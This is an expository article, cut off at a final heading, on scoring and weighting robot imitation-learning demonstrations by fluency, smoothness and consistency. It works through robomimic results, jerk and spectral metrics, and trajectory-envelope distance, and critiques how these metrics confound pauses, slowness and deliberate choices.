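# Weighting robot demonstrations by how fluent the demonstrator looks

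## Mixed-quality demonstrations and why fluency is used to sort them

Imitation learning is a way of programming a robot by example. People perform a task with the robot while a computer records the robot's states and actions, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a *policy*, a rule that picks the next action from sensor readings. Each recording is a demonstration (or episode), and the person who gives it is the demonstrator. Demonstrators differ in skill and style, so any large set of recordings is uneven. Curation means scoring the demonstrations, then keeping, dropping or reweighting them.

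One easy way to score demonstrations is by fluency, the visible ease of a movement, which includes how smooth, fast and consistent across repetitions it is. Demonstrations full of hesitation (pauses, slowing, reversals, small corrections) then get less weight or are excluded.

Suppose a person is teaching a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf with two free spots, one on the left and one on the right, and either would do. The person lifts the cup to the shelf, pauses for two seconds, and sets it down on the left. A score that penalises pauses ranks this demonstration below one that goes straight to the left-hand spot, although nothing in the movement was clumsy.

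### Recording people and cloning them

The standard way to learn from such recordings is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, write its objective as

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\|\pi_\theta(s)-a\|^2 .$$

For every state $s$ in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until the policy's action $\pi_\theta(s)$ is as close as possible to the action $a$ that the person took there. The formula doesn't account for whether $a$ was a good action, and it weights every recorded moment equally. At 20 recorded steps per second, the two-second pause at the shelf contributes forty examples of standing still, all in nearly the same state, while the movement that ends it contributes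 only a few. A policy whose only input is the current state has no information about how long the arm has been still, so it may stay still, which is a real reason to weed out hesitation.

The contents of a dataset also depend on the recording device. *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compares three low-cost ways of giving demonstrations. In kinesthetic teaching, the demonstrator moves the arm through the task by hand while its motors cancel only gravity. The robot's controller is off, so the recording contains poses but no commands. The team therefore resets the scene, replays the poses as targets, and records the difference between each target and the arm's current pose as the action. With a virtual-reality controller, the operator presses a button to fix a reference pose, and the robot's gripper then follows the hand's movement relative to it. Releasing the button stops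 the robot so that the operator can bring the hand back to a comfortable position. A 3D mouse (a "spacemouse" in most papers) works more like a joystick, with which the operator sets the direction and size of the gripper's motion without tracing the path by hand.

Li and colleagues model the recorded state-action pairs as $(s,a)\sim\phi_x(\pi_{\mathcal{H}}(s),\rho)$, where $\pi_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the person's own policy, $\phi_x$ is the bias of device $x$, and $\rho$ is the physics of the scene. The person's policy therefore reaches the dataset only through the device's bias. They had one person, equally practised on all three devices, give 100 demonstrations per device for each of three tasks. Policies trained on the hand-guided recordings did best at opening a drawer and at turning over a glass.

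### What a cloned policy does when demonstrators disagree

Suppose that, from the same state in front of the shelf, half the demonstrators move the cup left at five centimetres a second and the other half move it right at the same speed. The action that minimises the squared error is the average, which is zero. If three in four go left, the average is a leftward movement at half the demonstrators' speed. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) shows the case of an even split, in which a policy cloned with squared error takes the zero action. The robot can therefore look hesitant even if no demonstrator hesitated.

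Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) state in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that when a state admits several separate valid actions, squared-error training returns their mean, which is typically not a valid action itself. For example, a robot arm can reach the same point in space with quite different joint settings, and averaging two of them can give a third that belongs to neither solution. They add that filtering the data down to one solution avoids the bad average but also removes alternatives that the robot may need when an obstacle or a joint limit rules that solution out.

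Alternatively, a policy can copy both. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) proposed diffusion models for this purpose. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action remains, so different starting noise can lead to different actions in the same state. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that in driving experiments, a basic diffusion policy could express conflicting left and right turns but could also be inconsistent in complex city navigation when it wasn't given a route.

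Copying both also needs more data than one might expect. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial task in which every observation had four equally valid kinds of action, and trained a policy on 1,000 observation–action pairs. When each observation had a single recorded action, as in ordinary demonstrations, the policy memorised that action and lost the other three kinds. Drawing a hundred samples from it instead of ten hardly helped. When the 1,000 pairs instead consisted of 100 actions for each of ten observations, the policy produced all four kinds evenly. The problem disappeared with 100,000 single-action pairs, but they argue that diffusion policies trained on robot datasets of typical size operate in or near the sparse-data regime where it occurs.

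For the cup, this third outcome is a policy that goes left when the arm's approach resembles the left-hand recordings and right otherwise, so incidental differences in arm position determine a choice that the demonstrators made freely. How much this matters on the usual benchmarks is less clear. As Chew Chia and colleagues summarise it, *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) found that generative policies trained on standard benchmarks show little variety of action and do not owe their success to it. Datres and colleagues likewise detected few states with several valid actions in standard simulation benchmarks, where plain regression stayed competitive. Such benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting when a policy has lost an alternative.

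### The robomimic multi-human data

Most of the debate over demonstration quality relies on one dataset, the multi-human part of robomimic, which Mandlekar and colleagues released with their 2021 study. Six operators controlled simulated robot arms with smartphones while watching a video stream in a web browser, from tens to several thousand miles away from the server. Two operators were experienced (the "better" tier), two were adequate ("okay"), and two were inexperienced ("worse"). The tasks were lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can between bins (Can), fitting a square nut over a rod (Square), and a two-armed handover of a hammer (Transport). Each operator gave 50 demonstrations of each of the first three tasks, for 300 per task. Transport needs two people at once, so its six sets of 50 come from pairs of operators, some from different tiers.

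Each operator has a single tier, so an inexperienced operator's cleanest and worst runs carry the same label. For Can and Square, all 300 demonstrations succeed, so the tiers for those tasks reflect how people completed them.

Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies on each tier separately and on mixtures. The table shows results for plain behaviour cloning (BC) and for BC-RNN, a version that uses a recurrent network to retain information about recent states. Success rates are percentages averaged over the best checkpoint from each of three training runs, which inflates them all somewhat.

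| Training data | Can: mean steps | Can: BC | Can: BC-RNN | Square: mean steps | Square: BC | Square: BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse (100) | 304 | 56.7 | 92.0 | 357 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Okay (100) | 181 | 72.0 | 95.3 | 265 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Better (100) | 143 | 83.3 | 99.3 | 185 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Worse + better (200) | 224 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 271 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Okay + better (200) | 162 | 90.7 | 100.0 | 225 | 56.7 | 74.0 |

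With equal numbers of demonstrations, the better tier gave better policies every time, and by a wide margin on Square. The curation literature starts from this observation. But whether adding inexperienced people's demonstrations helped or hurt depended on the learner. Adding 100 "worse" demonstrations to the 100 "better" ones lowered plain BC's results by seven points on Can and twelve on Square. The same addition raised BC-RNN's result on Square from 66.0 to 73.3, which is within noise of its result when 100 "okay" demonstrations were added instead.

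Averaging cannot fully explain the losses, because even the plain BC policies in this table output a mixture of five Gaussian distributions, which could in principle represent more than one action. The mixture did help. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced it with a single predicted action in BC-RNN, performance on the multi-human data fell substantially, with a relative drop of 58 per cent on Transport. A mixture can also help by absorbing noise, however, so this does not prove that the operators had separate strategies. Memory seems to be another part of the explanation. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people may act on more than the current observation. For example, a person usually ends a pause because of something that happened earlier or something they are thinking.

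The 2021 networks are outdated, but the data is still the standard test bed. *RoboDrop* (2026) treats 100 demonstrations per task as reliable and the other 200 as naturally suboptimal, then checks whether its scores separate the two groups. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) runs curation tests on Lift, Square and Transport, and concludes that the demonstrations people perceive as good do not necessarily produce the best policy. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) audits smoothness scores, using the tiers of Can and Square as skill labels.

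The mean steps column largely explains why fluency is appealing. Inexperienced operators took about twice as long as experienced ones, roughly 15 seconds compared with 7 on Can. Duration is therefore the most obvious sign of skill in this data that doesn't require labels.

### From fluency to a weight

The reasoning that leads from a halting movement to a smaller role in training has four steps:

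1. Observe the fluency of a demonstration, by computing a number from the recorded motion (usually from the path or speed of the gripper).
2. Infer from that number how skilled the demonstrator was, or how confident.
3. Assign the demonstration a weight.
4. Train the policy on the weighted data.

In the simplest version, steps three and four change the cloning objective to

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i w_i \sum_t \|\pi_\theta(s^i_t)-a^i_t\|^2 ,$$

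where $w_i$ is the weight of demonstration $i$. Equal weights give back ordinary behaviour cloning, and a filter is the special case in which every weight is either one or zero.

Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, make the fullest case for this chain. For the second step, they rely on research into human movement. Skilled reaching follows smooth paths that minimise jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), and people who need larger corrective signals add more motor noise. They conclude that smoothness is part of skill, not just correlated with it. They treat hesitation, like tremor and device artefacts, as a source of noise in the signal.

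The fourth step splits the training loss into two parts. One is the gap between the policy's action and the average demonstrated action in each state, which training can shrink. The other is the spread of the demonstrated actions around that average, which no policy can reduce. If unskilled demonstrators cause the spread, removing them lowers it. The simplest form of the calculation assumes that the clean and the noisy demonstrators aim at the same average action. That assumption fails at the shelf, where some fluent people go left and others go right. This produces a large spread, which a filter can reduce only by discarding the demonstrations for one of the spots.

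Skill and confidence can also differ in the second step, though it tends to treat them as the same. An expert can be unsure which of two good spots to use, and a beginner can move briskly to a bad one. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge the beginner's case when they call smoothness "necessary but not sufficient" for quality, but the expert's case suggests it may not be necessary either.

### Why a person hesitates

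The inference assumes that disfluency comes from poor motor skill, and there is evidence for this beyond the robomimic tiers. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach three tasks by hand guiding, joystick and hand gestures. They observed that successful demonstrators moved more smoothly and seemed to plan the whole task before starting, and that recordings with excessive hesitation were less likely to work when the robot replayed them. Repeat attempts were typically more direct and more reliable.

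The same study shows how much of the effect an awkward interface can produce. Wrapping a cable took these people about 24 seconds by hand and more than a minute by joystick. Their skill at wrapping cables had not changed, but the joystick forced them to break one motion into separate shifts and turns, and some had to think about which button to press. Nor did slower always mean worse. On the simplest task, picking up a peg, joystick demonstrations took half as long again as hand-guided ones, yet 99 per cent of their replays succeeded, against 88 per cent. (A replay tests the recording itself, and a policy trained on it might behave differently.)

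Kulkarni and colleagues found that their smoothness scores rank hand guiding above virtual reality and virtual reality above the 3D mouse on the benchmark from Li's study. They consider this a success because the policies rank the same way. That makes the scores useful for choosing a device but worrying as a measure of the person, since the same demonstrator was behind all the policies. In Li's third task, pressing the pump of a sanitiser bottle, replaying hand-guided poses did not reproduce the force of the push. The team corrected for this in software, which made the recorded actions jerky in a way the demonstrator's movements were not.

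People slow down for steps that need precision, such as lining up a probe with a contact point or a nut with a rod, and a policy needs examples of the slow part to learn these steps. Kulkarni and colleagues report that demonstrations their operators rated as easier also scored as smoother, and they take this as agreement between the score and perceived quality of execution. But difficulty depends on the situation as much as on the person, so demanding steps would explain the correlation about as well as clumsy operators would.

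The last cause is a person deciding what to do. Datres and colleagues list the ways in which one observation can have several valid actions: demonstrators with different styles, choices that are equally good, and factors that the sensors do not capture. Equally good choices and uncaptured factors are also natural reasons for a person to stop and think. The pause over the shelf marks a state where more than one action is acceptable or the demonstrator cannot tell which is right. It may be the only evidence of that ambiguity in the recording, since the hand then goes to one spot and the recording does not show the other option. The robomimic tiers contain no information about this ambiguity because they grade operators, and no one asked the operators what they were unsure of.

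The four causes of halting motion call for different treatment. Clumsy motion, such as a beginner's wobble, is a candidate for removal, and a device artefact, such as a joystick's stutter, is a candidate for repair. Careful alignment, such as the slow last centimetre of an insertion, should stay in the data. Where the demonstrator paused to decide between two options, as the person with the cup did for two seconds, it may be worth recording the other option as well. Weighting based only on how halting the motion was cannot separate these cases, so it removes all four.

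## Measuring smoothness and speed in a single demonstration

The idea that smooth motion is a sign of skill comes from laboratory studies of reaching. Flash and Hogan (1985), in *The coordination of arm movements*, treated reaching as an optimisation problem. Of all the ways to bring the hand from one point to another in a given time, their model predicts the one with the least jerk, meaning the smallest total of squared jerk over the movement. For a straight reach from $x_i$ to $x_f$ that lasts $d$ seconds, the solution, as Shadmehr and Wise write it in their supplementary documents for *Computational Neurobiology of Reaching and Pointing*, is

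$$x(t)=x_i+(x_f-x_i)\left[10\left(\tfrac{t}{d}\right)^3-15\left(\tfrac{t}{d}\right)^4+6\left(\tfrac{t}{d}\right)^5\right].$$

The hand speeds up and slows down gradually, so a graph of its speed is a single symmetrical bell that peaks at 1.875 times the average speed. Flash and Hogan found that the model matched the general shape and the measured details of planar arm movements.

The second argument Kulkarni and colleagues use to link corrections with uneven paths comes from a 1998 paper by Harris and Wolpert, who proposed that the noise in a motor command grows with its size. The same principle explains the tradeoff between speed and accuracy. A faster reach needs stronger commands, which scatter the end points more widely, so a person who has to hit a small target slows down.

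Both arguments concern a person reaching through free space to a target they have already chosen. They apply much less to work that needs precision or contact. In *On the analysis of movement smoothness*, Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues (2015) list slow movements, movements that require accuracy, and the movements of people who have had a stroke among those that alternately speed up and slow down. They attribute this unevenness to both the performer's control and the constraints of the task. For example, healthy people who have to pass through an intermediate point on the way to a target can slow sharply there. Each task therefore has its own minimum of unevenness, and they warn against comparing smoothness between different tasks. Handling objects adds to the unevenness. *Novel Platform for Quantitative Assessment of Functional Object Interactions After Stroke* predicted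 less smooth movement in a cup-and-ball task because the object and the hand interact. A robot demonstration usually chains several such tasks (reach, grasp, carry, insert).

The theories account even less for how a person chooses a target. The minimum-jerk formula takes the target $x_f$ as given and has no term for the time spent choosing it. Balasubramanian and colleagues advise against scoring exploratory movements, because an analyst who doesn't know what the person was attempting can't tell a planned interruption from an unplanned one. An analyst would have the same difficulty with the pause over the shelf with two free spots.

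### Four versions of one reach

The scores that robot researchers have built on these ideas are easiest to compare on a simple case. Suppose a gripper starts 40 centimetres from the robot's base and has to move straight outwards to a point 80 centimetres away, and a computer records its position 20 times per second, as in robomimic. Four people demonstrate:

- The smooth reach covers the 40 centimetres in one minimum-jerk stroke of two seconds.
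- The half-speed reach is the same stroke, stretched to four seconds.
- The paused reach covers 20 centimetres in one second, stands still for two seconds, then covers the other 20 centimetres in one second.
- The corrected reach is the smooth reach followed by a deliberate move of 10 centimetres sideways, which takes one second. The person has changed their mind about the spot.

Bassi ran a similar comparison by computer, using three synthetic pick-and-place demonstrations built from minimum-jerk strokes: a short one, the same one at half speed, and one with a correction before the grasp (lift, shift sideways, descend again). Each had the same small random jitter added. None of the three includes a pause, so the effect of pausing has to be worked out from the formulas.

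### Duration and path length

Duration is the number of recorded steps $T$ times the interval between them, $\Delta t$. Path length adds up the distance between successive gripper positions,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|x_{t+1}-x_t\| .$$

Duration is four seconds for both the half-speed and the paused reach. Path length is the same for every reach except the corrected one, since standing still covers no distance. Path length also depends on where the objects were. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) object to it in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* because starting positions and goal distances differ between demonstrations that people carried out equally well. The objection also applies, less directly, to duration, because a more distant object takes longer to reach at the same speed.

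### Mean jerk

A recording contains positions, so a program has to estimate jerk from differences. It takes four successive positions, forms their third difference, and averages the size of the result over the demonstration:

$$\bar{J}=\frac{1}{T-3}\sum_{t=1}^{T-3}\frac{\|x_{t+3}-3x_{t+2}+3x_{t+1}-x_t\|}{\Delta t^{3}} .$$

For a noise-free minimum-jerk stroke of length $D$ and duration $d$, the average absolute jerk is about $23.1\,D/d^3$. The smooth reach scores 1.15 metres per second cubed. At half speed, velocity halves, acceleration falls to a quarter and jerk to an eighth, so the slower copy scores 0.14. The simplest way to look skilled by this measure is therefore to move slowly, whereas scoring by duration favours moving fast.

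The pause has two opposing effects. Stopping halfway forces the person to make two short, quick strokes instead of one long one, and their jerk averages 4.62, four times that of the smooth reach. The two seconds of standing still then add forty samples with almost no jerk, which halves the average to 2.31. A longer pause would improve the score further. With a six-second pause, the paused reach would score the same as the smooth one, and with a longer pause it would score better. Where the arm has to come to rest anyway, for instance between carrying the cup to the shelf and lowering it, stopping adds no extra jerk, so any wait improves the score.

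These figures hold only for a noise-free recording. The third difference adds up position errors with weights of 1, 3, 3 and 1, then divides by $\Delta t^3$, which at 20 steps per second is 0.000125. If every coordinate of every recorded position has an independent random error of about a tenth of a millimetre, even a motionless arm has an average jerk of about 5.7. The smooth reach rises to about 5.8 and the half-speed reach to about 5.7, so an eightfold difference shrinks to two per cent. This explains why jerk barely separated the original from its half-speed copy in Bassi's comparison, and why their order switched in about a third of the 30 random draws of jitter, although the correction still came out worst.

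A program can smooth the positions before taking differences, but Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that the same movement gives different smoothness values after different filtering, so all the data in a comparison has to be filtered the same way. They also note that a fixed amount of sensor noise distorts the scores of slow movements more, because they contain less signal.

Hogan and Sternad (2009) showed in *Sensitivity of smoothness measures to movement duration, Amplitude, and Arrests* that jerk measures with physical units vary counterintuitively with smoothness, while a dimensionless one properly quantifies common deviations from smooth movement. One dimensionless version is the total squared jerk over the movement, multiplied by the cube of the duration and divided by the square of the peak speed. (Balasubramanian and colleagues print a fifth power of the duration, but the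 units cancel only with a cube.) On this measure, the smooth and half-speed reaches both score 205. The paused reach scores about 26,000, and a longer pause raises the score further. Two jerk scores can therefore rate the same hesitation in opposite ways, and Bassi's audit uses plain mean jerk.

### Spectral arc length

The dimensionless version is still very sensitive to noise, and rehabilitation researchers looked for a measure less affected by it to track how patients' movements recover after a stroke. Balasubramanian and colleagues had earlier introduced the *spectral arc length* (SAL), which uses a Fourier transform to break the speed of the hand or gripper over time into waves of different frequencies. The strength of each wave, plotted against its frequency, is the spectrum. When speed rises and falls once in a bell shape, the signal consists almost entirely of low-frequency waves,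 so its spectrum drops quickly and stays low. Repeated speeding up and slowing down adds bumps that make the curve longer. The score is the negative of the curve's length, so values closer to zero mean smoother motion.

In its first form, the score always measured the curve from 0 to 20 hertz, which made it depend on speed. A slower movement has a spectrum squeezed against the left edge of the graph, so the curve falls almost vertically and then runs flat, and a right angle is longer than a diagonal. The 2015 paper corrected this with a version called SPARC:

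$$\text{SPARC}=-\int_0^{\omega_c}\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{\omega_c}\right)^2+\left(\frac{d\hat V}{d\omega}\right)^2}\,d\omega,\qquad \hat V(\omega)=\frac{V(\omega)}{V(0)} .$$

Here $V(\omega)$ is the spectrum at frequency $\omega$, and dividing by $V(0)$ removes the effect of the movement's size. The cutoff $\omega_c$ is the frequency beyond which the spectrum stays below a chosen threshold, up to a fixed maximum. Because the cutoff depends on the movement and the frequency axis is scaled to match, a slow copy of a movement gets the same score as a fast one. Point-to-point reaching by healthy people scores around −1.6.

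The evidence for SPARC comes mostly from that kind of movement. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review, cites a systematic review that found SPARC to be the only valid smoothness score for reaching to point or grasp after a stroke. *Comparison of Various Smoothness Metrics for Upper Limb Movements* tested it on healthy people making forward and backward movements, in sets with and without a pause. SPARC did not vary with duration, unlike the three scores computed directly from speed over time. But only those three differed between sets with and without a pause, and they gave a different result from SPARC on which direction was smoother.

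*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) also used SPARC, with some caution, to evaluate trained robots pushing a bowl across a table, scoring only the motion before first contact. One policy's scores ranged from −2.72, for a four-second run, to −11.13, for a fifteen-second run in which the arm moved back and forth above the bowl, though both runs succeeded.

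Kulkarni and colleagues cite this clinical record in support of their own score, but the formula they use differs from both clinical versions:

$$\text{SAL}=-\sum_{k=1}^{T/2}\sqrt{\Delta f^{2}+\Delta L_k^{2}}\,,\qquad \Delta L_k=\log\frac{|V_k|+\varepsilon}{|V_{k-1}|+\varepsilon}\,.$$

$V_k$ is the spectrum at the $k$-th of several evenly spaced frequencies, called bins, and $\Delta f$ is the spacing between them. $\Delta L_k$ is the change in the logarithm of the spectrum from one bin to the next, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The formula has no adaptive cutoff, so it sums every bin up to the highest frequency the recording can represent, which is 10 hertz at 20 steps per second. It also measures the curve of the logarithm of the spectrum, not of the spectrum itself.

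On an ordinary scale, the faint high frequencies lie near zero and add little to the curve's length beyond the horizontal distance. On a logarithmic scale, a jump from 0.001 to 0.002 is as tall as a jump from 1 to 2, so faint noise at frequencies where the movement has almost no energy adds as much length as strong noise would. Neighbouring bins that contain only random noise differ in height by an average of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, however weak the noise is (as long as it is well above $\varepsilon$). Every two extra time steps in the recording add one bin, so each extra step should lengthen the curve by about 0.347.

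The robomimic data fits this prediction closely. On the Can task, Bassi measured an average curve length of 44.9 for the better operators, whose demonstrations average 143 steps, and 100.4 for the worse operators, whose demonstrations average 304. The curve length grows by 0.345 per extra step, which is about what it would be if nearly every bin that a longer demonstration adds were noise.

The smooth reach has 20 bins, the corrected one 30, and the other two 40 each. With the tenth-of-a-millimetre errors from before, noise outweighs the movement from about the fifth bin on, so the half-speed copy's arc is about 14 units longer than the original's, although the copy is just as smooth. In Bassi's comparison too, the half-speed copy had the worst SAL, and slowing the reach worsened SAL more than correcting it did. Without noise, the effect would nearly vanish, because the log spectrum of a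 smooth reach falls steadily, and dividing a steady slope into more steps barely lengthens it.

The pause also adds length by splitting the speed profile into two bells, three seconds apart. Their waves reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at others, such as half a hertz, which leaves peaks and dips in the spectrum. These peaks and dips are a real sign of an interrupted movement, but the formula adds their length to the length from the extra bins that come with any four-second recording.

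### Trajectory-envelope distance

SAL depends only on speed, so it contains no information about where the gripper went. Kulkarni and colleagues designed their second score, *trajectory-envelope distance* (TED), to capture this. It measures how far the recorded motion strays from a smoothed copy of itself, in four steps:

1. Cut the demonstration wherever the gripper opens or closes. A grasp or release usually comes with an abrupt change of motion, and the cut keeps that change from counting against the demonstrator.
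2. Within each piece, treat the first and last fifth separately from the middle, and fit each part with a Bézier curve, a smooth curve whose shape depends on a limited number of control points. The program begins with ten or twelve points, adds another wherever the gap to the recording is largest, and stops after at most twenty rounds.
3. Smooth the gripper's orientation by averaging over short windows of time.
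4. Line up the recording with its smooth copy using dynamic time warping, a method that lets one sequence stretch or wait for the other so that similar points match. TED is the average gap between the matched points.

In symbols,

$$d_{\text{TED}}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(t,s)\in P}\sqrt{\|x_t-\tilde x_s\|^2+w^2\,\theta_{ts}^2}\,,$$

where $P$ is the list of matched pairs, $\tilde x_s$ is a point on the smooth copy, $\theta_{ts}$ is the angle between the two orientations, and $w$, which Kulkarni and colleagues set to 0.25, determines how much the angle counts. Lower values mean smoother motion. They kept the same settings for all their experiments.

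Their reasoning is that a curve with few control points cannot follow rapid wobbles, so the gap that remains consists mostly of wobble. But such a curve also cuts corners, and a sharp, purposeful change of direction leaves a gap too. In Bassi's comparison, TED gave the demonstration with the correction the worst score and the half-speed copy the best. (Bassi wrote a new version of TED from the published description, so the original code might behave somewhat differently.)

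Pausing hardly affects TED. The smooth, half-speed and paused reaches all follow the same straight line, and a Bézier curve whose control points lie on a line stays on that line. The curve keeps moving during the two-second stop, but the time warping can match all the samples from the pause to the nearest point on the curve. Those matches have almost no gap, so a long pause would lower the average gap in a demonstration that wobbles elsewhere. Only the corrected reach, which turns a corner, leaves a large gap.

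TED therefore stays roughly the same if the person with the cup pauses above the shelf for two seconds to decide. It gets worse if the same person starts towards the right-hand spot and then switches to the left, even though they could be equally unsure in both cases.

### Total spectral power

Sojib and colleagues propose a score that needs only one Fourier transform for each coordinate. They take the gripper's position in three dimensions, compute the power of each coordinate at every frequency (the squared size of its Fourier transform), and add everything up:

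$$W=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}|X_{j,k}|^2 .$$

Demonstrations with a lower $W$ rank higher. The argument is that oscillations and abrupt corrections add high-frequency power, so clumsy demonstrations have a larger total.

Adding up all the frequencies undoes the separation that the Fourier transform made. Parseval's theorem, a standard result, states that the total power of a signal across its frequencies equals the total of its squared values over time, apart from a constant that depends on convention. With the transform that Sojib and colleagues define, this gives

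$$W=T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|x_t\|^2=T^2\times(\text{average squared distance from the origin}).$$

$W$ therefore depends on how long the demonstration lasted and how far the gripper was from the origin of the coordinate system, but not on the order of the positions. Shuffling the recorded positions would make the gripper jump around the room but leave $W$ unchanged.

Wobble adds very little to the total. With the origin at the robot's base, a tremor that swings one centimetre to either side raises the $W$ of the smooth reach by about 0.013 per cent, while one extra time step, a twentieth of a second, raises it by about five per cent. The half-speed reach scores four times as high as the smooth one, the paused reach 3.8 times, and the corrected reach 2.8 times. If the origin were at the gripper's first position instead, the paused reach would score 3.1 times as high and the corrected reach 3.5 times,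 so which of the two counts as worse depends on the origin.

The check depends on how a program prepares the signal. Sojib and colleagues do not describe subtracting the average position, and their sum includes the zero frequency, which represents that average. Subtracting it first would remove the dependence on the origin, but $W$ would then equal $T^2$ times the spread of the positions, and the half-speed copy would still score four times as high. Dividing the power by $T$, another common convention, reduces the factor to two. For the score to reflect smoothness, the program would have to add up only the high frequencies or compare them with the low ones. If it started from speed or acceleration instead, the total would measure how vigorous the movement was.

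Sojib and colleagues argue that $W$ captures finer detail than path length because it emphasises how often and how consistently people adjust their motion. The formula as they state it doesn't support this, although they report better policies after filtering with it. That improvement is less surprising given that inexperienced operators take much longer in robomimic, so a score that grows with the square of duration will rank most of their demonstrations low.

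### How the scores order the four reaches

The table lists noise-free values calculated directly from the formulas. For SAL, it gives the number of bins, which largely determines the score when a recording is noisy. Higher numbers are worse in every row.

| Score | Smooth | Half speed | Paused | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (s) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Path length (cm) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
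| Mean jerk (m/s³) | 1.15 | 0.14 | 2.31 | 1.54 |
| Dimensionless jerk | 205 | 205 | 26,200 | 2,070 |
| SAL: number of bins | 20 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Total power (smooth = 1) | 1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

Duration, SAL and total power rank the smooth reach first, the corrected one second and the two four-second reaches last. This suggests that on noisy recordings the two spectral scores largely measure duration indirectly. Path length and TED set the corrected reach apart from the others but hardly change with the pause. Only the two jerk scores clearly separate the paused reach from the half-speed one, and a longer pause improves one of them and worsens the other. A curator who combines SAL with TED because one measures time and the other space, as Kulkarni and colleagues suggest, therefore has one score that gives similar results for a pause and slow motion and another that is almost unaffected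 by a pause.

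## Consistency across repeated demonstrations

Smoothness and duration scores are calculated from one recording at a time, so they also reflect the difficulty of the task. Comparing a person's demonstrations with each other removes some of this effect. If fitting a nut over a rod makes everyone slow down, a practised teacher slows down by about the same amount each time, while a beginner may slow a little on one attempt and stop altogether on the next. This comparison measures skill by how consistently a person repeats a movement, regardless of its speed or smoothness.

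In *Consistency Matters*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the spread of each motion score over a set of demonstrations rather than its absolute value. They argue that the absolute value depends on the workspace, because a person steering an arm through a tight space cares more about avoiding collisions than about moving gracefully.

### Two studies of people teaching by hand

In both studies, people moved the robot's arm through the task by hand. In the first, 24 people taught a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to press buttons at nine positions on one face of a cardboard box. Each trial consisted of one demonstration per position. Everyone did three trials in one session and three more one to three days later, which gives 144 sets of nine demonstrations. In the second study, 30 people taught a UR5, a single industrial arm, to pick up a bottle of liquid from four positions, carry it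 under an obstacle and put it down without spilling. Each person did this before and after a practice period, which gives 60 sets.

The team computed ten numbers for each demonstration. Three are path lengths (of the gripper's position, its rotation and the joints), and two measure jerk (of the gripper and the joints). The other five are the curvature of the path, the effort of the motors, the distance from the joints' limits, how freely the arm could move from its posture, and how early an observer could guess the target. They left out the last measure for the bottle, which had only one destination.

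For each set, they calculated the range of every number (its largest value minus its smallest) and put the ranges on a common scale. They then split the sets into two groups using k-means, an algorithm that places two centres among the sets, assigns each set to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its sets, and repeats until nothing changes. They called the group with smaller ranges "consistent". They trained a separate learner on each set, which contained one person's demonstrations from one trial or phase, and tested the learner's trajectories in simulation. Most of the results below are for a statistical learner called TP-GMM, and the last two rows are for a diffusion model.

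| Test | Success, consistent sets | Success, inconsistent sets |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons, demonstrated positions | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Buttons, new positions | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Bottle, demonstrated positions | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Bottle, new positions | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Bottle, demonstrated positions, diffusion | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Bottle, new positions, diffusion | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Sakr and colleagues do not report how many bottle sets were inconsistent, but their averages allow an estimate. With TP-GMM, success on the demonstrated positions averaged 0.66 before practice and 0.80 after it, or about 0.73 overall. Consistent sets averaged 0.79 and inconsistent ones 0.25, which gives 0.73 overall only if about seven of the 60 sets were inconsistent. The results for new positions give the same number. For the buttons, the means, standard errors and test statistic suggest that roughly ten of the 144 sets were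 inconsistent. The large gaps in the table are therefore differences between most of the data and a few extreme cases. Some of those cases may come from the same person, since each person contributed several sets.

Many of the inconsistent button sets were also first trials. People began by pushing the robot's shoulder joint to its limit to get around the box, and later found an easier way. Over the six trials, success rose from 0.52 to 0.85 on the demonstrated buttons and from 0.51 to 0.70 on new positions. The range of path lengths narrowed after one trial, and the range of jerk after two. But success improved significantly only between sessions, not within either one. Consistency and success both improved with practice, but at different times, and some of the link between them may come from whatever else people learned.

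### How well the ranges predict success

Sakr and colleagues state in their abstract that the consistency measures predict 70 and 89 per cent of task success in the two studies, and estimate success at new positions with 76 and 91 per cent "accuracy". These figures are values of $R^2$, the share of the variation in success that a regression accounts for. They fitted the regressions to the same data they report on, and describe no test on new people.

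That matters because the regressions are very flexible. For the bottle, a stepwise procedure chose from nine ranges, the consistent/inconsistent label, and the squares and pairwise products of these predictors, a total of 64 possible terms for 60 data points. The final model of success at new positions has 19 terms. Two of them have coefficients of about +12 and −12 and largely cancel out, which is common when predictors are nearly redundant. Adjusting for the number of terms lowers the four figures to between 64 and 86 per cent, but this doesn't account for the search that chose the terms. The simple correlations are better evidence. In both studies, sets with wider ranges of path length and jerk tended to produce less successful learners.

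### What a wide range can mean

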